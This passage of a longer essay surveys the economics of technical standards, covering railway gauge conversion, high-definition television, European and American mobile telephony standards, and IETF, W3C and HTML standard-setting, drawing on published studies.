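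Government action did not always help. Canadian legislators had seen the trouble that mixed gauges caused in Britain, and in 1851 they imposed 5 feet 6 inches on the Great Western Railway of Ontario. The railway had wanted 4 feet 8½ inches, to connect with American lines on both sides. In 1865 and 1866 it laid a third rail to carry standard-gauge trains, and two American railways paid a substantial share of the cost. The Grand Trunk, the other big Canadian system, tried adjustable wheels, which worked badly, and then converted its main lines in 1872 and 1873. The legislators were right that a common gauge would matter, but they did not treat the American lines as part of the network.

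Long-distance grain traffic made each change of gauge more expensive, and growing railway companies gained from using a single gauge on the lines they controlled. By Puffert's measure, the average share of the continent's track that a train could reach without a change of gauge rose from 18% in 1865 to 42% in 1870 and 90% in 1890.

The South, which used a five-foot gauge, was the last large region to change. Its railway managers agreed on a plan in February 1886. On 31 May and 1 June they stopped their trains, and over 36 hours workers pulled up spikes, moved rails inward and spiked them down again along 13,000 miles of track. The new gauge was 4 feet 9 inches, close enough to the standard for trains to run through. The railways altered their locomotives and wagons in the months before and after. The conversion cost an estimated $150 per mile, because the roadbed, the expensive part of a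 railway, could stay as it was.

The Southern railways were also running a cartel with the steamship lines (Gross, 2019, *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*). Gross compared rail and steamship freight on 52 routes before and after the gauge change. Traffic moved from ships to trains, most strongly on shorter routes, but total shipments did not grow measurably up to 1890 and the cartel did not change its prices. Gross argues that the cartel gave the railways a way to coordinate and recover their costs, but also kept the savings from reaching customers. Congress outlawed such arrangements in 1890. Other regions had converted without a cartel, through takeovers, payments between companies and ordinary negotiation.

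Puffert reports that most railway engineers today would prefer a somewhat wider gauge, though they expect only small gains from it. The gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches won because it was already in use at both ends of the busiest routes, and technical merit played almost no part. In Puffert's computer simulations of railways choosing their gauges, the final map depended heavily on which lines came first. But the choice did not hold up locomotive design. Broad gauges had once allowed more powerful engines, but designers in the 1840s and 1850s found other ways to get much of that power on narrower track. Settling on a slightly inferior standard did little harm because engineers could improve nearly everything around it.

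### High-definition television

Engineers had less room for this with television equipment, because a broadcast format fixes much of what a receiver can do. *Standard Setting in High-Definition Television* (Farrell and Shapiro, 1992) compared how three economies were choosing a successor to their existing systems. It was written before the United States had made its choice.

Japan's public broadcaster, NHK, started first, in the late 1960s, and developed a single analogue system, Hi-Vision, for satellite transmission. The basic technology cost NHK about $150 million, and including related work, Japanese firms and the government may have spent as much as $1.3 billion. By November 1991 Hi-Vision was on the air for eight hours a day, but one of the cheaper sets cost around $8,000. European firms and the European Community started a joint project in 1986 and developed another largely analogue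 system, HD-MAC. Satellite broadcasters resisted even the transitional version, which they thought was little better than their existing system.

The American process was slower, though nobody had delayed it in order to learn more. Local television stations could not charge viewers more for a sharper picture and did not want to buy new transmitters. But they feared that cable or satellite companies would adopt high definition without them, and that the FCC would give unused television frequencies to mobile phones. In 1987 they asked the FCC to act. It set up what amounted to a contest to fit a high-definition signal into one ordinary television channel. There were 23 proposals in 1988 and six when testing began in 1991.

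Before the June 1990 deadline for entries, many experts thought an all-digital television system was about ten years away. On the last day General Instrument, which few had treated as a serious contender, entered one. Within a year every remaining competitor except NHK had switched to digital too.

Farrell and Shapiro saw two advantages in the American approach. An outsider such as General Instrument could enter, whereas a government picking one developer early would surely not have picked it. And a later standard could use better and cheaper technology, which matters because a standard is hard to improve once people own equipment built to it. The United States had learned this with colour television. It adopted its system in 1953, and much of the world chose better ones developed about 15 years later. Farrell and Shapiro even suggested that choosing a standard later, within reason, might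 bring high definition to a fifth of households sooner.

Farrell and Shapiro also found faults in the contest. The testers could measure picture quality but had no comparable way to measure the future cost of receivers, so the process favoured expensive systems. The contest also committed scarce frequencies to local stations when satellite or cable could have carried the signal. They warned against giving competition all the credit, because the United States also chose later, when the technology had improved.

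After the tests, the remaining American competitors combined their designs in a "Grand Alliance". *HDTV* (Alvarez, Chen and colleagues, 1999) describes the Alliance's work. The FCC adopted a digital standard based on the Alliance's system in December 1996. Regular broadcasts began in 1998, and full-power stations ended analogue transmission in 2009. Europe abandoned HD-MAC in 1993 and moved to digital broadcasting, at first mostly in standard definition. Japan started digital high-definition broadcasts by satellite in 2000 but kept its analogue service until 2007.

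So the late contest produced the approach that all three regions eventually used. But early standardisation gave Japanese viewers who could afford a set high definition about seven years before Americans had it. Neither early choice committed its region permanently. Europe could drop HD-MAC easily because hardly any households had bought receivers for it, while Japan already had viewers to serve, so it ran two systems side by side for years.

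### What a single case can and cannot show

A single well-documented case can show that something is possible. The Southern railways show that an industry can abandon an entrenched standard in two days when conversion is cheap and a few managers control most of the track. American television shows that an open contest can produce an option that the experts had ruled out for the time being.

A single case cannot show how often harmful lock-in happens. Liebowitz and Margolis make this point, and found no documented example in private markets that convinced them. In laboratory experiments from 2009, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found no case of participants staying with an inferior product, as quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), a blog post on the keyboard dispute. This is some evidence against excess inertia, though a laboratory market lacks the thousands of people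 who have spent months learning one layout.

The famous cases are a poor sample because writers choose striking ones. Suppose 1,000 industries settle on a standard and ten get stuck with a bad one. If historians write about eight of those ten and eight of the other 990, half of the published cases will be about lock-in, although it happened in 1% of industries. Selection can also make lock-in look rarer than it is. People retell the 1886 gauge change because it was a feat, while an industry that considered a similar change and gave up leaves little to write about.

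David conceded in 1999 that keyboards and railway gauges are useful illustrations rather than typical cases, because both standards were settled long ago and the technologies around them are still in use. Most standards face more frequent disruption, so these two probably make standards look more durable than they usually are. Both also concern compatibility, not safety.

A historical case also cannot show what would have happened if people had chosen differently. Nobody knows how typewriters would have developed around the Ideal keyboard. Television allows a closer comparison because three economies faced the same problem, but they chose at different times and watched one another. Many Europeans wanted to abandon their own system because they expected the American contest to produce a better one.

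Fax machines, which Farrell and Shapiro also studied, allow a slightly better comparison. The same international committee set worldwide standards for two generations of machine, in 1976 and 1979. The first generation never exceeded 180,000 machines in North America, while the second reached 5.7 million by 1990. Farrell and Shapiro attribute the difference mainly to quality, since the later machines sent a page in one minute instead of three, and perhaps also to cheaper long-distance calls. Both generations had a common standard, so the standard alone cannot explain why only one became widely used.

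## Mobile telephony: one mandated standard in Europe, several in the United States

Digital mobile telephony comes closer to an experiment than keyboards, railways or television do. In the 1990s Europe and the United States introduced much the same service, but European governments made every operator use one standard, while the US government let operators choose. Other countries took one approach or the other, so researchers can compare dozens of markets.

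### Opposite rules for the same service

The first generation of mobile networks (1G) carried calls as analogue signals and spread in the 1980s. The second (2G) was digital and could carry about three to six times as many calls on the same radio frequencies. The third (3G) added fast data.

In the first generation of mobile telephony, the United States had a single standard. The FCC approved one analogue system for the whole country, while European countries often picked systems incompatible with their neighbours', so a phone might stop working at the border. In 1982 Europe's telephone administrations set up a working party, the Groupe Spécial Mobile, to write a common digital standard, which became known by the group's initials, GSM. Operators from 13 countries promised in September 1987 to deploy it, and a European directive reserved a shared band of frequencies (Gandal, Salant and Waverman,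 2003, *Standards in wireless telephone networks*). The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) took over the text in 1989 and completed it. ETSI's standards are formally voluntary, but EU policy in effect obliged second-generation (2G) operators to use GSM, according to *Wireless Infrastructure*, a 2009 book chapter by Cowhey and Aronson.

When the FCC auctioned 2G licences, it let the winners use any technology, and they chose among four. GSM, TDMA and iDEN divide a radio channel into time slots and give each call its own slots. CDMA, which the Californian company Qualcomm developed, lets many calls share a channel at once and gives each a code that the receiver uses to separate it from the others. CDMA can usually fit more calls into the same frequencies.

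In the United States, customers on different standards, such as GSM and CDMA, could call each other because operators connected their networks. The network effect was therefore much weaker than in the messaging example, where users of the two systems could not reach each other. A common standard still let customers use their phones on other operators' networks when they travelled (*roaming*), and let manufacturers sell the same equipment to a whole continent.

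The two markets also differed in ways that had nothing to do with the standard.

| | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Analogue (1G) networks | Different systems in different countries | One national system |
| Digital (2G) standard | GSM for every operator | Operators chose among four |
| 2G licences | Germany awarded one by 1989; every country had a GSM operator by March 1995 | First auction ended in March 1995 |
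| 2G frequencies | One band shared by all countries | Different bands from Europe's, plus converted analogue frequencies |
| Who pays for a call to a mobile | The caller | The mobile user who receives it |

Some of these differences could explain a European lead by themselves. In early 1998 the oldest GSM networks had been running for about six years, but none on the new American licences had run for more than three. Americans who paid for incoming calls had a reason to keep their phones switched off. Americans also had cheap, reliable landlines, which Cowhey and Aronson give as a reason the United States moved to 2G late.

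### Adoption, launch dates and prices

Gruber and Verboven (2001), in *The evolution of markets under entry and standards regulation*, used yearly data on 140 countries from 1981 to 1997. They assumed that adoption starts slowly, speeds up and levels off as the market fills, and estimated how much rival systems within a country flattened this S-shaped curve. Thirteen of the 118 countries with analogue networks had more than one system, as did 8 of the 87 with digital networks.

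In their most detailed estimates, rival analogue systems slowed the growth of adoption by 6–7% a year, with adoption measured as the ratio of people who have a mobile phone to people who will eventually get one but have not yet. If a country with one system reached half of its eventual users after five years, an otherwise identical country with rival systems would have reached about 42%.

That finding is uncertain because it depends on the model used. The detailed estimates assume that countries that start late eventually catch up completely. The slowdown was about 4% a year in simpler versions of the model, and close to zero in one that allowed some countries to stay behind.

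The estimates for digital systems, which are the ones relevant to GSM, are much weaker. Rival digital systems appear to slow growth by 8–13% a year, but the margin of error is wide enough to include a 20% gain. Only about 15 of the 1,050 yearly observations come from countries with rival digital systems, and Gruber and Verboven say it was too early to draw reliable conclusions. They found a clearer effect from competition between operators, which raised the growth of digital adoption by 12–18% a year in their main estimates, whatever standard the operators used.

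Koski and Kretschmer (2005), in *Entry, Standards and Competition*, studied when digital service started, how fast people signed up and what calls cost in 32 industrialised countries from 1991 to 2000, with 25 in the main estimates. Countries that mandated one standard started earlier and then gained users faster, but calls cost more. Koski and Kretschmer attribute the lower prices elsewhere to operators with incompatible systems competing harder for new customers, who are likely to stay because switching to an incompatible network means buying a new phone.

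The result for adoption appears only after two statistical corrections, one for price and adoption affecting each other, and one because the first countries to launch were probably those where the service looked most profitable. With no correction, or with only the first, the effect of a single standard is too small to distinguish from chance. Koski and Kretschmer take this as a sign that earlier studies missed a real effect, but it could also mean that the effect is fragile.

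The study's price estimate is implausibly large. The study reports prices in logarithms, which would mean that calls are more than 200,000 times as expensive under a single standard. This is probably because it treats each country's rule as fixed for the decade and also includes a separate term for each country, leaving very little information to distinguish the rule's effect from everything else about the country. Rival standards could plausibly have led to price wars, but these numbers do not establish that they did. Nokia, which made GSM equipment, helped fund the research.

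Koski and Kretschmer also could not isolate the effect of charging people for incoming calls. Only the United States, Canada and, until 1999, Mexico did this. All three had unusually slow adoption, but they had also left the choice of standard to operators. With so few countries, statistical methods can do little to separate the effects of the two policies.

Europe's lead in adoption was temporary, whatever its cause. Cabral and Kretschmer report that by the mid-2000s adoption was similar in the two markets and roaming was almost seamless in both. Europeans had gained a few years of earlier and more convenient service. This was a substantial benefit, but it looks smaller the later a researcher compares the two markets.

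*International Cooperation and the Logic of Networks* (Bach, 2000) argues that the common standard, GSM, gave European manufacturers a market large enough to make them world leaders. GSM had a billion users by 2004 and 2.5 billion by June 2007, most of them outside Europe. In 2004 four European companies (Ericsson, Nokia, Siemens and Alcatel) held 81% of the market for GSM-family network equipment.

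### How CDMA reached the third generation

Gandal and colleagues set out the case against a mandate before anyone knew how 3G would turn out. A single standard lowers the cost of equipment and gives customers a wider range of phones, while several standards allow different kinds of service and keep pressure on each technology to improve. American CDMA networks already offered more and better data services than GSM networks did. Because customers on connected networks can call each other whatever standard they use, Gandal and colleagues thought that wide coverage probably mattered more to customers than a common standard. They did not measure the benefits of either approach and left the question to later research.

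The strongest evidence for the American approach is that both main 3G standards used CDMA, a technique that no European operator could have deployed under the 2G rules. When European and Japanese companies chose a radio technology for 3G, they dropped GSM's time slots in favour of a version of CDMA called W-CDMA, because CDMA also used frequencies efficiently when carrying large amounts of data. The American standard, CDMA2000, was an upgrade of Qualcomm's existing system.

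American spectrum auctions helped create demand for CDMA. Operators that had paid large sums for frequencies wanted to carry as many calls on them as possible, and several big ones, including Sprint and the companies that later formed Verizon Wireless, chose CDMA, Qualcomm's system. This fits Cabral and Salant's argument that firms have more reason to invest in research when they do not have to share every improvement with a rival.

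But Qualcomm had developed its CDMA system before the FCC held its first 2G auction, so the auctions gave CDMA a commercial trial but did not prompt its invention. The American auctions also came late, as the choice of a television standard had. If the FCC had sold licences in 1989, when Germany awarded its first, CDMA would not have been ready, and American operators would probably have chosen systems that used time slots.

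CDMA also benefited from a mandate. South Korea required its operators to use CDMA for 2G because it wanted to build an export industry in the equipment. CDMA stayed in commercial use because governments made different choices, including South Korea's mandate. If every country had mandated Europe's standard, CDMA would have had no 2G customers, and engineers designing 3G would have had to judge it from laboratory work and trials.

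### The third-generation count

Governments and equipment makers began planning 3G in 1985 as a single worldwide standard. The European Union and Japan wanted W-CDMA to be that standard. Qualcomm, whose patents W-CDMA needed, refused to license them if it became the only standard, and the US government backed Qualcomm. The International Telecommunication Union eventually approved three main versions: W-CDMA, CDMA2000 and a Chinese one. The EU allowed more than one standard in principle, but it required each member country to have at least one operator using W-CDMA. Cabral and Salant say that European regulators also allocated frequencies in a way that made CDMA2000 difficult to deploy.

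Europe's plan started badly. The EU had called for 3G services by the end of 2002, but no operator in its member countries met that date with W-CDMA. At the end of January 2003, CDMA2000 had almost 32 million subscribers worldwide and W-CDMA had 160,000. In Japan, where both were on sale, KDDI had signed up 5.3 million CDMA2000 customers in less than a year, while its larger rival DoCoMo doubted that it would reach its target of 320,000 for W-CDMA. Gandal and colleagues warned that Europe's commitment to W-CDMA might prove "a very costly public policy decision" if CDMA2000 kept its lead.

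The count was weak evidence of which technology was better, because it compared an upgrade with a new system. An operator with a CDMA network could move to CDMA2000 by replacing some radio equipment at its base stations and updating software. W-CDMA needed largely new equipment, and in Europe it also needed new licences, because the EU did not let operators run 3G on their 2G frequencies. Operators spent more than $100 billion on those licences at auction, and the collapse of the telecoms boom in 2001 left many of them heavily in debt. European policy was partly to blame for W-CDMA's delay, but the delay did not mean that customers had rejected the technology.

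Five years later, by March 2008, 211 operators in 91 countries were using W-CDMA. It had gained 80 million subscribers during 2007, a growth rate of 81%, which implies a total of about 180 million. Cowhey and Aronson concluded that it had become the main approach to 3G. It probably still had fewer users than CDMA2000, because they also report more than 486 million 3G subscribers worldwide in July 2007, and W-CDMA can account for well under half of them. CDMA2000 had gone from having 200 times as many subscribers as W-CDMA to having between two and three times as many. W-CDMA was catching up because operators with GSM networks, who served most of the world's mobile users, were choosing it as their next step.

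### From rival standards to releases

CDMA2000 lost the contest for 3G subscribers because it had no successor. In 2008 three technologies were competing to become the fourth generation (4G): Long Term Evolution (LTE), backed by the W-CDMA camp; Ultra Mobile Broadband, backed by Qualcomm; and WiMAX, backed by Intel and others. Cowhey and Aronson thought 4G planning was unlikely to produce a single technology.

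Verizon Wireless, the largest American CDMA operator, chose LTE, the successor to GSM and W-CDMA, in late 2007. It did so together with Vodafone, its part-owner, which ran GSM and W-CDMA networks in Europe. Qualcomm stopped work on Ultra Mobile Broadband, a competing standard, in November 2008. The first commercial LTE networks opened in Stockholm and Oslo in December 2009, and Sprint, which had launched WiMAX in the United States, later moved to LTE as well. This outcome would have surprised anyone who judged standards policy by 3G subscribers in 2003, when Europe's side seemed to be losing, or who relied on the expert view in 2008 that several 4G standards would last.

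LTE came from the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), which standards bodies from Europe, the United States, Japan and South Korea founded in 1998 to write the W-CDMA standard. 3GPP publishes numbered releases, each with a fixed set of specifications that manufacturers can build to while engineers work on the next. Release 8 introduced LTE around the end of 2008, and Release 10 made it faster in 2011. Release 15 introduced 5G in 2018, and Releases 16, 17 and 18 extended it in 2020, 2022 and 2024. No rival 5G system has reached comparable commercial use.

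This process has produced radical changes as well as incremental ones. LTE dropped CDMA, the technique that both main 3G standards had used, and spread data over many narrow channels instead. Switching standards is easier for mobile networks than it was for television because most people replace their phones every few years, one phone can contain radios for several generations, and an operator can run old and new networks side by side. When switching is this easy, the ability to revise a standard weakens the case for trying rivals first, as in the variant of Choi's example with a low switching cost. The 3GPP timetable would not work for a standard whose users keep their equipment for thirty years.

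Companies still compete within a single standards process. They propose rival techniques to 3GPP and argue over which ones go into a release, partly because they want to own patents that every manufacturer has to license. LTE also faced outside competition while engineers were writing it, from WiMAX, which already used a similar way of sending data. 5G has had no such rival, so nobody can say whether a competing system would have made it better or brought it sooner.

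### Adoption and invention

The comparison gives moderate evidence that a common standard speeds adoption. Europe launched digital service sooner, and both cross-country studies point towards faster adoption under one standard. The effect could be anywhere from nearly nothing to several percentage points of growth a year, and some of Europe's lead came from earlier licences and from charging callers instead of the people they called. The evidence also bears more on having one standard than on mandating it. In Gruber and Verboven's data, 79 of the 87 countries with digital networks had one system, and many of them could pick GSM after seeing it work elsewhere, whereas Europe had to commit before any digital network had opened.

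The evidence on invention comes from one technology, CDMA. No study cited here measures research spending, patents or the speed of later improvements under a mandated standard and under operators' free choice. The CDMA case shows that a mandated standard can leave out the technique its own supporters will want for the next generation, but not that this happens often or that operators choosing freely will usually find the better technique.

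Comparing countries also understates the value of rival standards, because the gains from an experiment spread to countries that took no part in it. Europe mandated GSM, enjoyed the benefits of scale, and then adopted CDMA for 3G after American and Korean operators had shown that it worked with millions of paying customers. A study that compared European and American networks in 2010 would have found CDMA-based 3G in both places and no sign that the American market had tested it first. The drawbacks of a single mandated standard therefore look smaller when one region adopts it than they would be if the whole world did.

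## Internet and web standards

Mobile engineers kept a common standard current by revising it every couple of years. Internet engineers also divided the network's standards into layers, so that people could change one layer without changing the others. They did their committee work in public, so researchers can study thousands of dated proposals, including those that failed.

### How the two main bodies work

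The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which dates from 1986, writes many of the standards that computers use to exchange data. Anyone can take part by attending a meeting or joining a mailing list, and governments have no formal role. Small committees called working groups do most of the work. A participant posts a proposal, called an Internet-Draft, and other members criticise it by email and at meetings three times a year. A draft lapses after six months unless its authors revise it. When a group's chair judges that there is "rough consensus", which means support from well over half of the active participants, a steering group reviews the text and asks the whole IETF for final objections. The IETF then publishes the text as a Request for Comments (RFC).

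Only some RFCs are standards. A standards-track RFC specifies what a product must do to work with others. The IETF labels the rest informational or experimental, and nobody has to comply with them. It uses these labels for practical advice and for ideas that are too new or too controversial to endorse. For example, one proposal for managing network congestion first appeared as an experimental RFC, and its ideas were later resubmitted as a standard.

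Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, founded the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) in 1994. According to *Modularity and the Evolution of the Internet* (Simcoe, 2015), he had first taken the web's core standards to the IETF but grew frustrated with its pace, because groups there had to deal with every possible technical objection. The W3C is more centralised, and most of its participants are engineers from companies that pay dues.

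In the 1980s the internet's standards had an official rival called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). National delegations aimed to write a complete set of OSI standards before anyone built products to them. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026), which draws lessons from internet history for AI agents, reports that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) instead expected proposals to come with working software, and changed them as people used them. The US government began requiring OSI in its purchases in 1990 and dropped the requirement in 1995, by which time the internet's standards had won. This outcome favours testing a design before making it a standard. But the internet's standards also had a head start, because universities already used Unix software that included them.

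### Why layers help

Engineers describe the internet as a stack of five layers. Cables and radio links form the physical layer. The link layer carries data across a single local network, and the internet layer gives each machine an address and forwards packets of data between networks. The transport layer can check that packets arrive complete and in order. Email and the web belong to the application layer. A standard interface connects each layer to its neighbours, so an engineer who follows the interface can ignore how the other layers work. For example, existing email programs worked over Wi-Fi without being rewritten.

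Standard interfaces between layers multiply the number of systems that people can build. If engineers develop three designs for each of five layers, users can combine those 15 designs into 243 systems (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3). Without standard interfaces, somebody would have to make each combination work separately.

Simcoe tested how well the layers separate by counting which IETF and W3C standards cite which others. A citation often means an engineer needs the cited standard to build the new one. If the layers work as intended, most citations should stay within one layer or go to an adjacent one. After leaving out citations within a single working group, and the security and network-management standards that serve every layer, Simcoe found that 89% did so, compared with the 44% expected if citations fell at random.

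The timing of citations is consistent with this. Citations from a standard's own working group came an average of 3.5 years after publication, those from elsewhere in the same layer after 6.7 years, and those from other layers after 8.9 years. Patents cited standards after an average of 8.2 years. Engineers whose parts depend closely on each other have to design them together, while people working in another layer can build on a stable interface years later.

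Layers also let firms specialise. A firm that had written a standard in one layer was about twice as likely as others to join a new working group in that layer. Large firms such as Cisco and Microsoft wrote many of the standards, but 1,299 organisations supplied an author for at least one RFC, and most contributed to only a few.

Citations show how engineers divided the work, but not how much more invention resulted, because there is no internet without layers to compare against. Simcoe points to the closed systems that IBM and AT&T once ran, where outsiders probably found it harder to add anything, but acknowledges that central control might have made the internet more secure.

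The interfaces themselves are hard to change, because everything on both sides depends on them. Around 1980, the designers of the internet layer gave each machine a 32-bit address, which allows about 4.3 billion addresses. The IETF finished a replacement with far more addresses, IPv6, in the 1990s. Three decades later, only about half of Google's users reach it over IPv6. Engineers avoided a shortage of addresses by letting many machines share one, a technique the IETF had published as an informational document, not as a standard.

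Security is harder to confine to one layer. Security standards cite standards from every part of the stack and are cited by them, and Simcoe concludes that some properties of a system do not divide into modules. Safety is often a property of a whole system too. Where it is, a committee cannot rewrite one safety requirement without checking its effect on the others, and so loses much of the flexibility that layers give the internet.

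### How commercial interests slowed the IETF

The share of people on IETF mailing lists who worked for private companies rose from about half in 1993 to more than 80% by 2001. Over the same period, the IETF took longer to finish its standards. Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, examined whether commercial interests caused the slowdown.

In Simcoe's model, some delay is useful because proposals improve while a committee argues. Suppose two firms each have a design, and firm A's is currently better. Another round of work would cost each firm 1 and make the final standard worth only 0.5 more to each, so together they would do better to stop now. But the firm whose design wins also earns an extra 6 in sales, and after another round the two designs would be equally likely to win. Firm B therefore expects to gain 2.5 from continuing (0.5 − 1 + 3), while firm A expects to lose 3.5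 (0.5 − 1 − 3).

If A could pay cash, it would offer B between 2.5 and 3.5 to settle, and both would be better off. Standards bodies usually discourage cash payments, so A has to make concessions instead, such as a technical compromise. If B gains only half as much from a concession as A loses, the most A would offer is worth 1.75 to B, which is too little for B to settle, so the argument continues. The model therefore predicts needless delay when firms have a private stake in the outcome and no efficient way to compensate the loser.

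Simcoe's study covered 2,601 drafts that working groups considered between 1993 and 2003. He measured commercial interest by the share of organisations on a group's mailing list that had .com or .net addresses, and called this share the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Standards took 774 days on average from first draft to last.

Commercial working groups may take longer because they get harder problems or slower chairs, so Simcoe needed a control group. He used informational and experimental documents, which go through the same review, often in the same working group, but give firms little to fight over. As the commercial share rose from 60% to 100%, standards took steadily longer, while the control documents took about as long as before.

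The size of the estimate depends on how Simcoe made the comparison. The last column shows each estimate multiplied by the 30-point rise in commercial participation.

| Comparison | Extra days per percentage point | Extra months over the decade |
|---|---|---|
| All published documents | 7.8 | 7.7 |
| Only standards and controls with similar characteristics | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| Similar documents from the same working group | 5.4 | 5.3 |
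| All documents, corrected for authors switching to the non-standard route | 12.3 | 12.1 |
| Standards alone, no control group | 4.2 | 4.1 |

The 12.3 estimate is very imprecise, and the true value could be close to zero or twice as large. The other estimates support a range of roughly 5 to 8 days per percentage point, so a delay of five to eight months is a reasonable summary. That is substantial for a process that takes about two years.

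Delays grew most in the application and transport layers at the top of the stack, where firms were launching new products, and least near the bottom, where the main standards were already in place. Simcoe suggests that the internet succeeded partly because engineers had settled many of its key standards before there was much money to be made from them. This is one of the better arguments for early standardisation, and it does not depend on network effects. A committee that waits for more knowledge also gives firms time to acquire products and patents to defend. The shortage of addresses is a drawback of settling early, since engineers around 1980 could not have known how many machines would need one.

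An earlier draft, Simcoe (2008), also found that standards that took longer were later cited more often in patents, journal articles and other standards. Simcoe thought this was probably because firms fight hardest over standards they expect to matter, though it could also mean that long arguments produce better standards. The standards that eventually succeeded had drawn more mailing-list discussion before publication, and groups with a higher commercial share did not produce more-cited standards. The 2010 version omits the analysis and mentions the result in a footnote with the same caution.

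The study does not measure whether the delay slowed invention. Internet-Drafts are public, so a firm can build a product from an unfinished draft if it accepts the risk of later revisions. The internet grew enormously during these years, and Simcoe considers the IETF's handling of the change fairly successful.

### When authors abandon a proposal

Many IETF proposals never become RFCs. In *Learning When to Quit*, Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino (2025) studied how draft authors decide whether to revise a proposal, publish it or give up. Most studies of innovation start from patents or published papers, so they leave out ideas that people dropped. The three researchers instead analysed 14,444 completed projects from the IETF's archive, which keeps every version of every draft.

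In their model, a proposal is either publishable or not, and its authors do not know which. Each revision takes time and gives a publishable proposal some chance of a breakthrough, after which its authors know the idea is good. Without a breakthrough, they become more doubtful, and they stop when another revision no longer seems worth the effort. The researchers chose the model's parameter values that best reproduce when real authors published or gave up.

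The estimates imply that about 60% of proposals are publishable, and that a publishable proposal has about a 17% chance of a breakthrough at each revision. A new proposal therefore has about a 10% chance of a breakthrough at its first revision. After five revisions without a breakthrough, the chance that the proposal is publishable has fallen to 37%, and the chance of a breakthrough at the next revision is 6%. After ten, the figures are 19% and 3%.

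Only about a third of the publishable ideas are published. Most of the others fail because their authors run out of patience, not because the IETF rejects them. Experienced authors, and those whose drafts attract more attention, learn faster whether their idea is good. Quick feedback is therefore valuable to a standards body even when it is negative, because it frees people to try something else.

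These estimates come from a model and depend on its assumptions. In robustness checks by Ganglmair and colleagues, the publishable share ranges from 45% to 72%, and the chance of a breakthrough from 10% to 29%. In the model, an idea also counts as good if it could get through the IETF, which is not quite the same as being useful.

Paying authors to keep revising is one possible remedy, but in a simplified two-period version of the model, it lowers the value of projects after subtracting the cost of the subsidy, because authors already weigh their own effort against their own reward. This calculation leaves out the benefit to everyone else who uses the standard, which could justify the subsidy.

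### What other firms do with a standard

Most of the invention that a standard makes possible happens outside the committee that wrote it. In *How Do Open Standards Influence Inventive Activity?*, Wen, Forman and Jarvenpaa (2014) studied firms that did not contribute to IETF standards but could make products that used them. For every 100 additional standards that commercial firms contributed in a technical area, the inventive output of these outside firms in that area was 18–20% lower. Standards written only by academics and other non-commercial authors were associated with more invention by outside firms.

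The drop was larger for small firms, and larger where the contributors also owned many of the related patents. An open standard is free to read, but a firm may still need a licence for the technology around it. The drop was somewhat smaller where only a few contributors owned those patents, perhaps because an outsider had fewer owners to negotiate with. Part of the drop may reflect timing, since standards tend to arrive as a technology matures.

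In a later paper, *The effects of technology standards on complementor innovations*, Wen, Forman and Jarvenpaa (2022) link standards to more high-impact inventions by complementors. They also examine whether the effect depends on patent rights and on a firm's ability to bring products to market. This result need not conflict with their earlier one, because a standard could remove the need for many small inventions that only connect incompatible products, while making a few important ones more valuable. In that case, whether standards appear to help outsiders would depend on whether a study counts all inventions or only the important ones. Other patent studies share this problem.

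Standards can also make products harder to tell apart. *Standardization and the Effectiveness of Online Advertising* (Goldfarb and Tucker, 2015) used randomised field tests that surveyed people who had seen a web advertisement and a control group to compare what they remembered. The industry had agreed on standard sizes and shapes so that advertisers could run one design on many websites. Most advertisements became less memorable as these formats spread, but highly original ones and those designed by advertising agencies were exceptions. Goldfarb and Tucker argue that this happened because plain advertisements in the same format are hard to tell apart.

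This result is only limited evidence about innovation, because an advertisement can be memorable without being new. Standard formats also made advertisements cheaper to place, which a memory test does not measure. Still, the exceptions suggest that a standard removes one easy way to be different but leaves creative work as a way to stand out.

### How HTML stalled and became a "living standard"

HTML, the language of web pages, uses short labels called tags to mark text as a heading, a link or a list. Many people made mistakes when writing pages, and browsers displayed those pages as best they could.

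The W3C published HTML 4.01 in December 1999 and then stopped developing the language. It wanted the web to move to XHTML, which follows the rules of XML, a stricter format for structured documents. Under those rules, a program that finds an error must stop processing the document normally, so one missing tag can make a browser show an error message instead of the page. The first version of XHTML, published in January 2000, kept HTML's vocabulary. Most websites that adopted it still labeled their pages as ordinary HTML, so browsers did not apply the strict rules. Internet Explorer, by far the most popular browser of the time, could not display pages labeled as XHTML until 2011.

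The W3C went further with XHTML 2, whose first draft came out in 2002. Its design was cleaner but deliberately incompatible with existing pages. Browser makers would have had to build a second system for pages that did not exist yet, and authors would have had to write pages that no browser could display. This was the same coordination problem as in the messaging example, and the W3C could not solve it because the browser makers did not want to switch.

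At a W3C workshop in June 2004, the browser makers Mozilla and Opera proposed extending HTML to support applications such as webmail, without breaking old pages. Attendees voted against it. Within days, people from Apple, Mozilla and Opera set up their own group, the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG). They decided that new features must work alongside existing pages, and that when the standard and the browsers disagreed, the standard should usually change. They also studied how browsers handled faulty pages and wrote a step-by-step procedure for reading any page, however many errors it contained, so that different browsers could display it in the same way.

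In 2006 Berners-Lee acknowledged that trying to move the whole web to XML at once had not worked. A new W3C group adopted the WHATWG's text as its starting point in 2007, and in 2009 the W3C announced that it would let the XHTML 2 group expire. The W3C completed HTML5 in October 2014, almost 15 years after HTML 4.01. By then, browsers had supported some of its best-known features, such as built-in video, for years.

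The W3C's choice probably explains only part of the lost time. Microsoft released Internet Explorer 6 in 2001 and did not release another major version for five years. Because that browser was dominant, even an excellent new version of HTML would have reached few users. People kept inventing while the standard stalled. Web developers used a feature that Microsoft had introduced in 1999 to update part of a page without reloading it, which made applications such as Gmail possible. But the stalled standard did shift some work to a proprietary product, as sites such as YouTube relied for video on Flash, a plug-in that a single company controlled.

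The WHATWG dropped version numbers in 2011 and began calling HTML a "living standard", which its editors correct and extend continuously. The W3C kept publishing numbered versions, and the two texts came to differ. In 2019 the W3C agreed to stop and to work on the WHATWG's version. A new feature now normally needs support from at least two browser makers, as well as tests that show whether a browser implements it correctly. This process keeps the IETF's old emphasis on working software without the long wait for a finished edition.

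Continuous revision suits the web because browsers update themselves every few weeks and old pages still work. But editors can easily add features and can rarely remove them, so the standard has grown to more than a thousand pages, and a new browser has to implement most of it. The arrangement also gives great power to Apple, Google and Mozilla, whose software almost every browser now uses to display pages.

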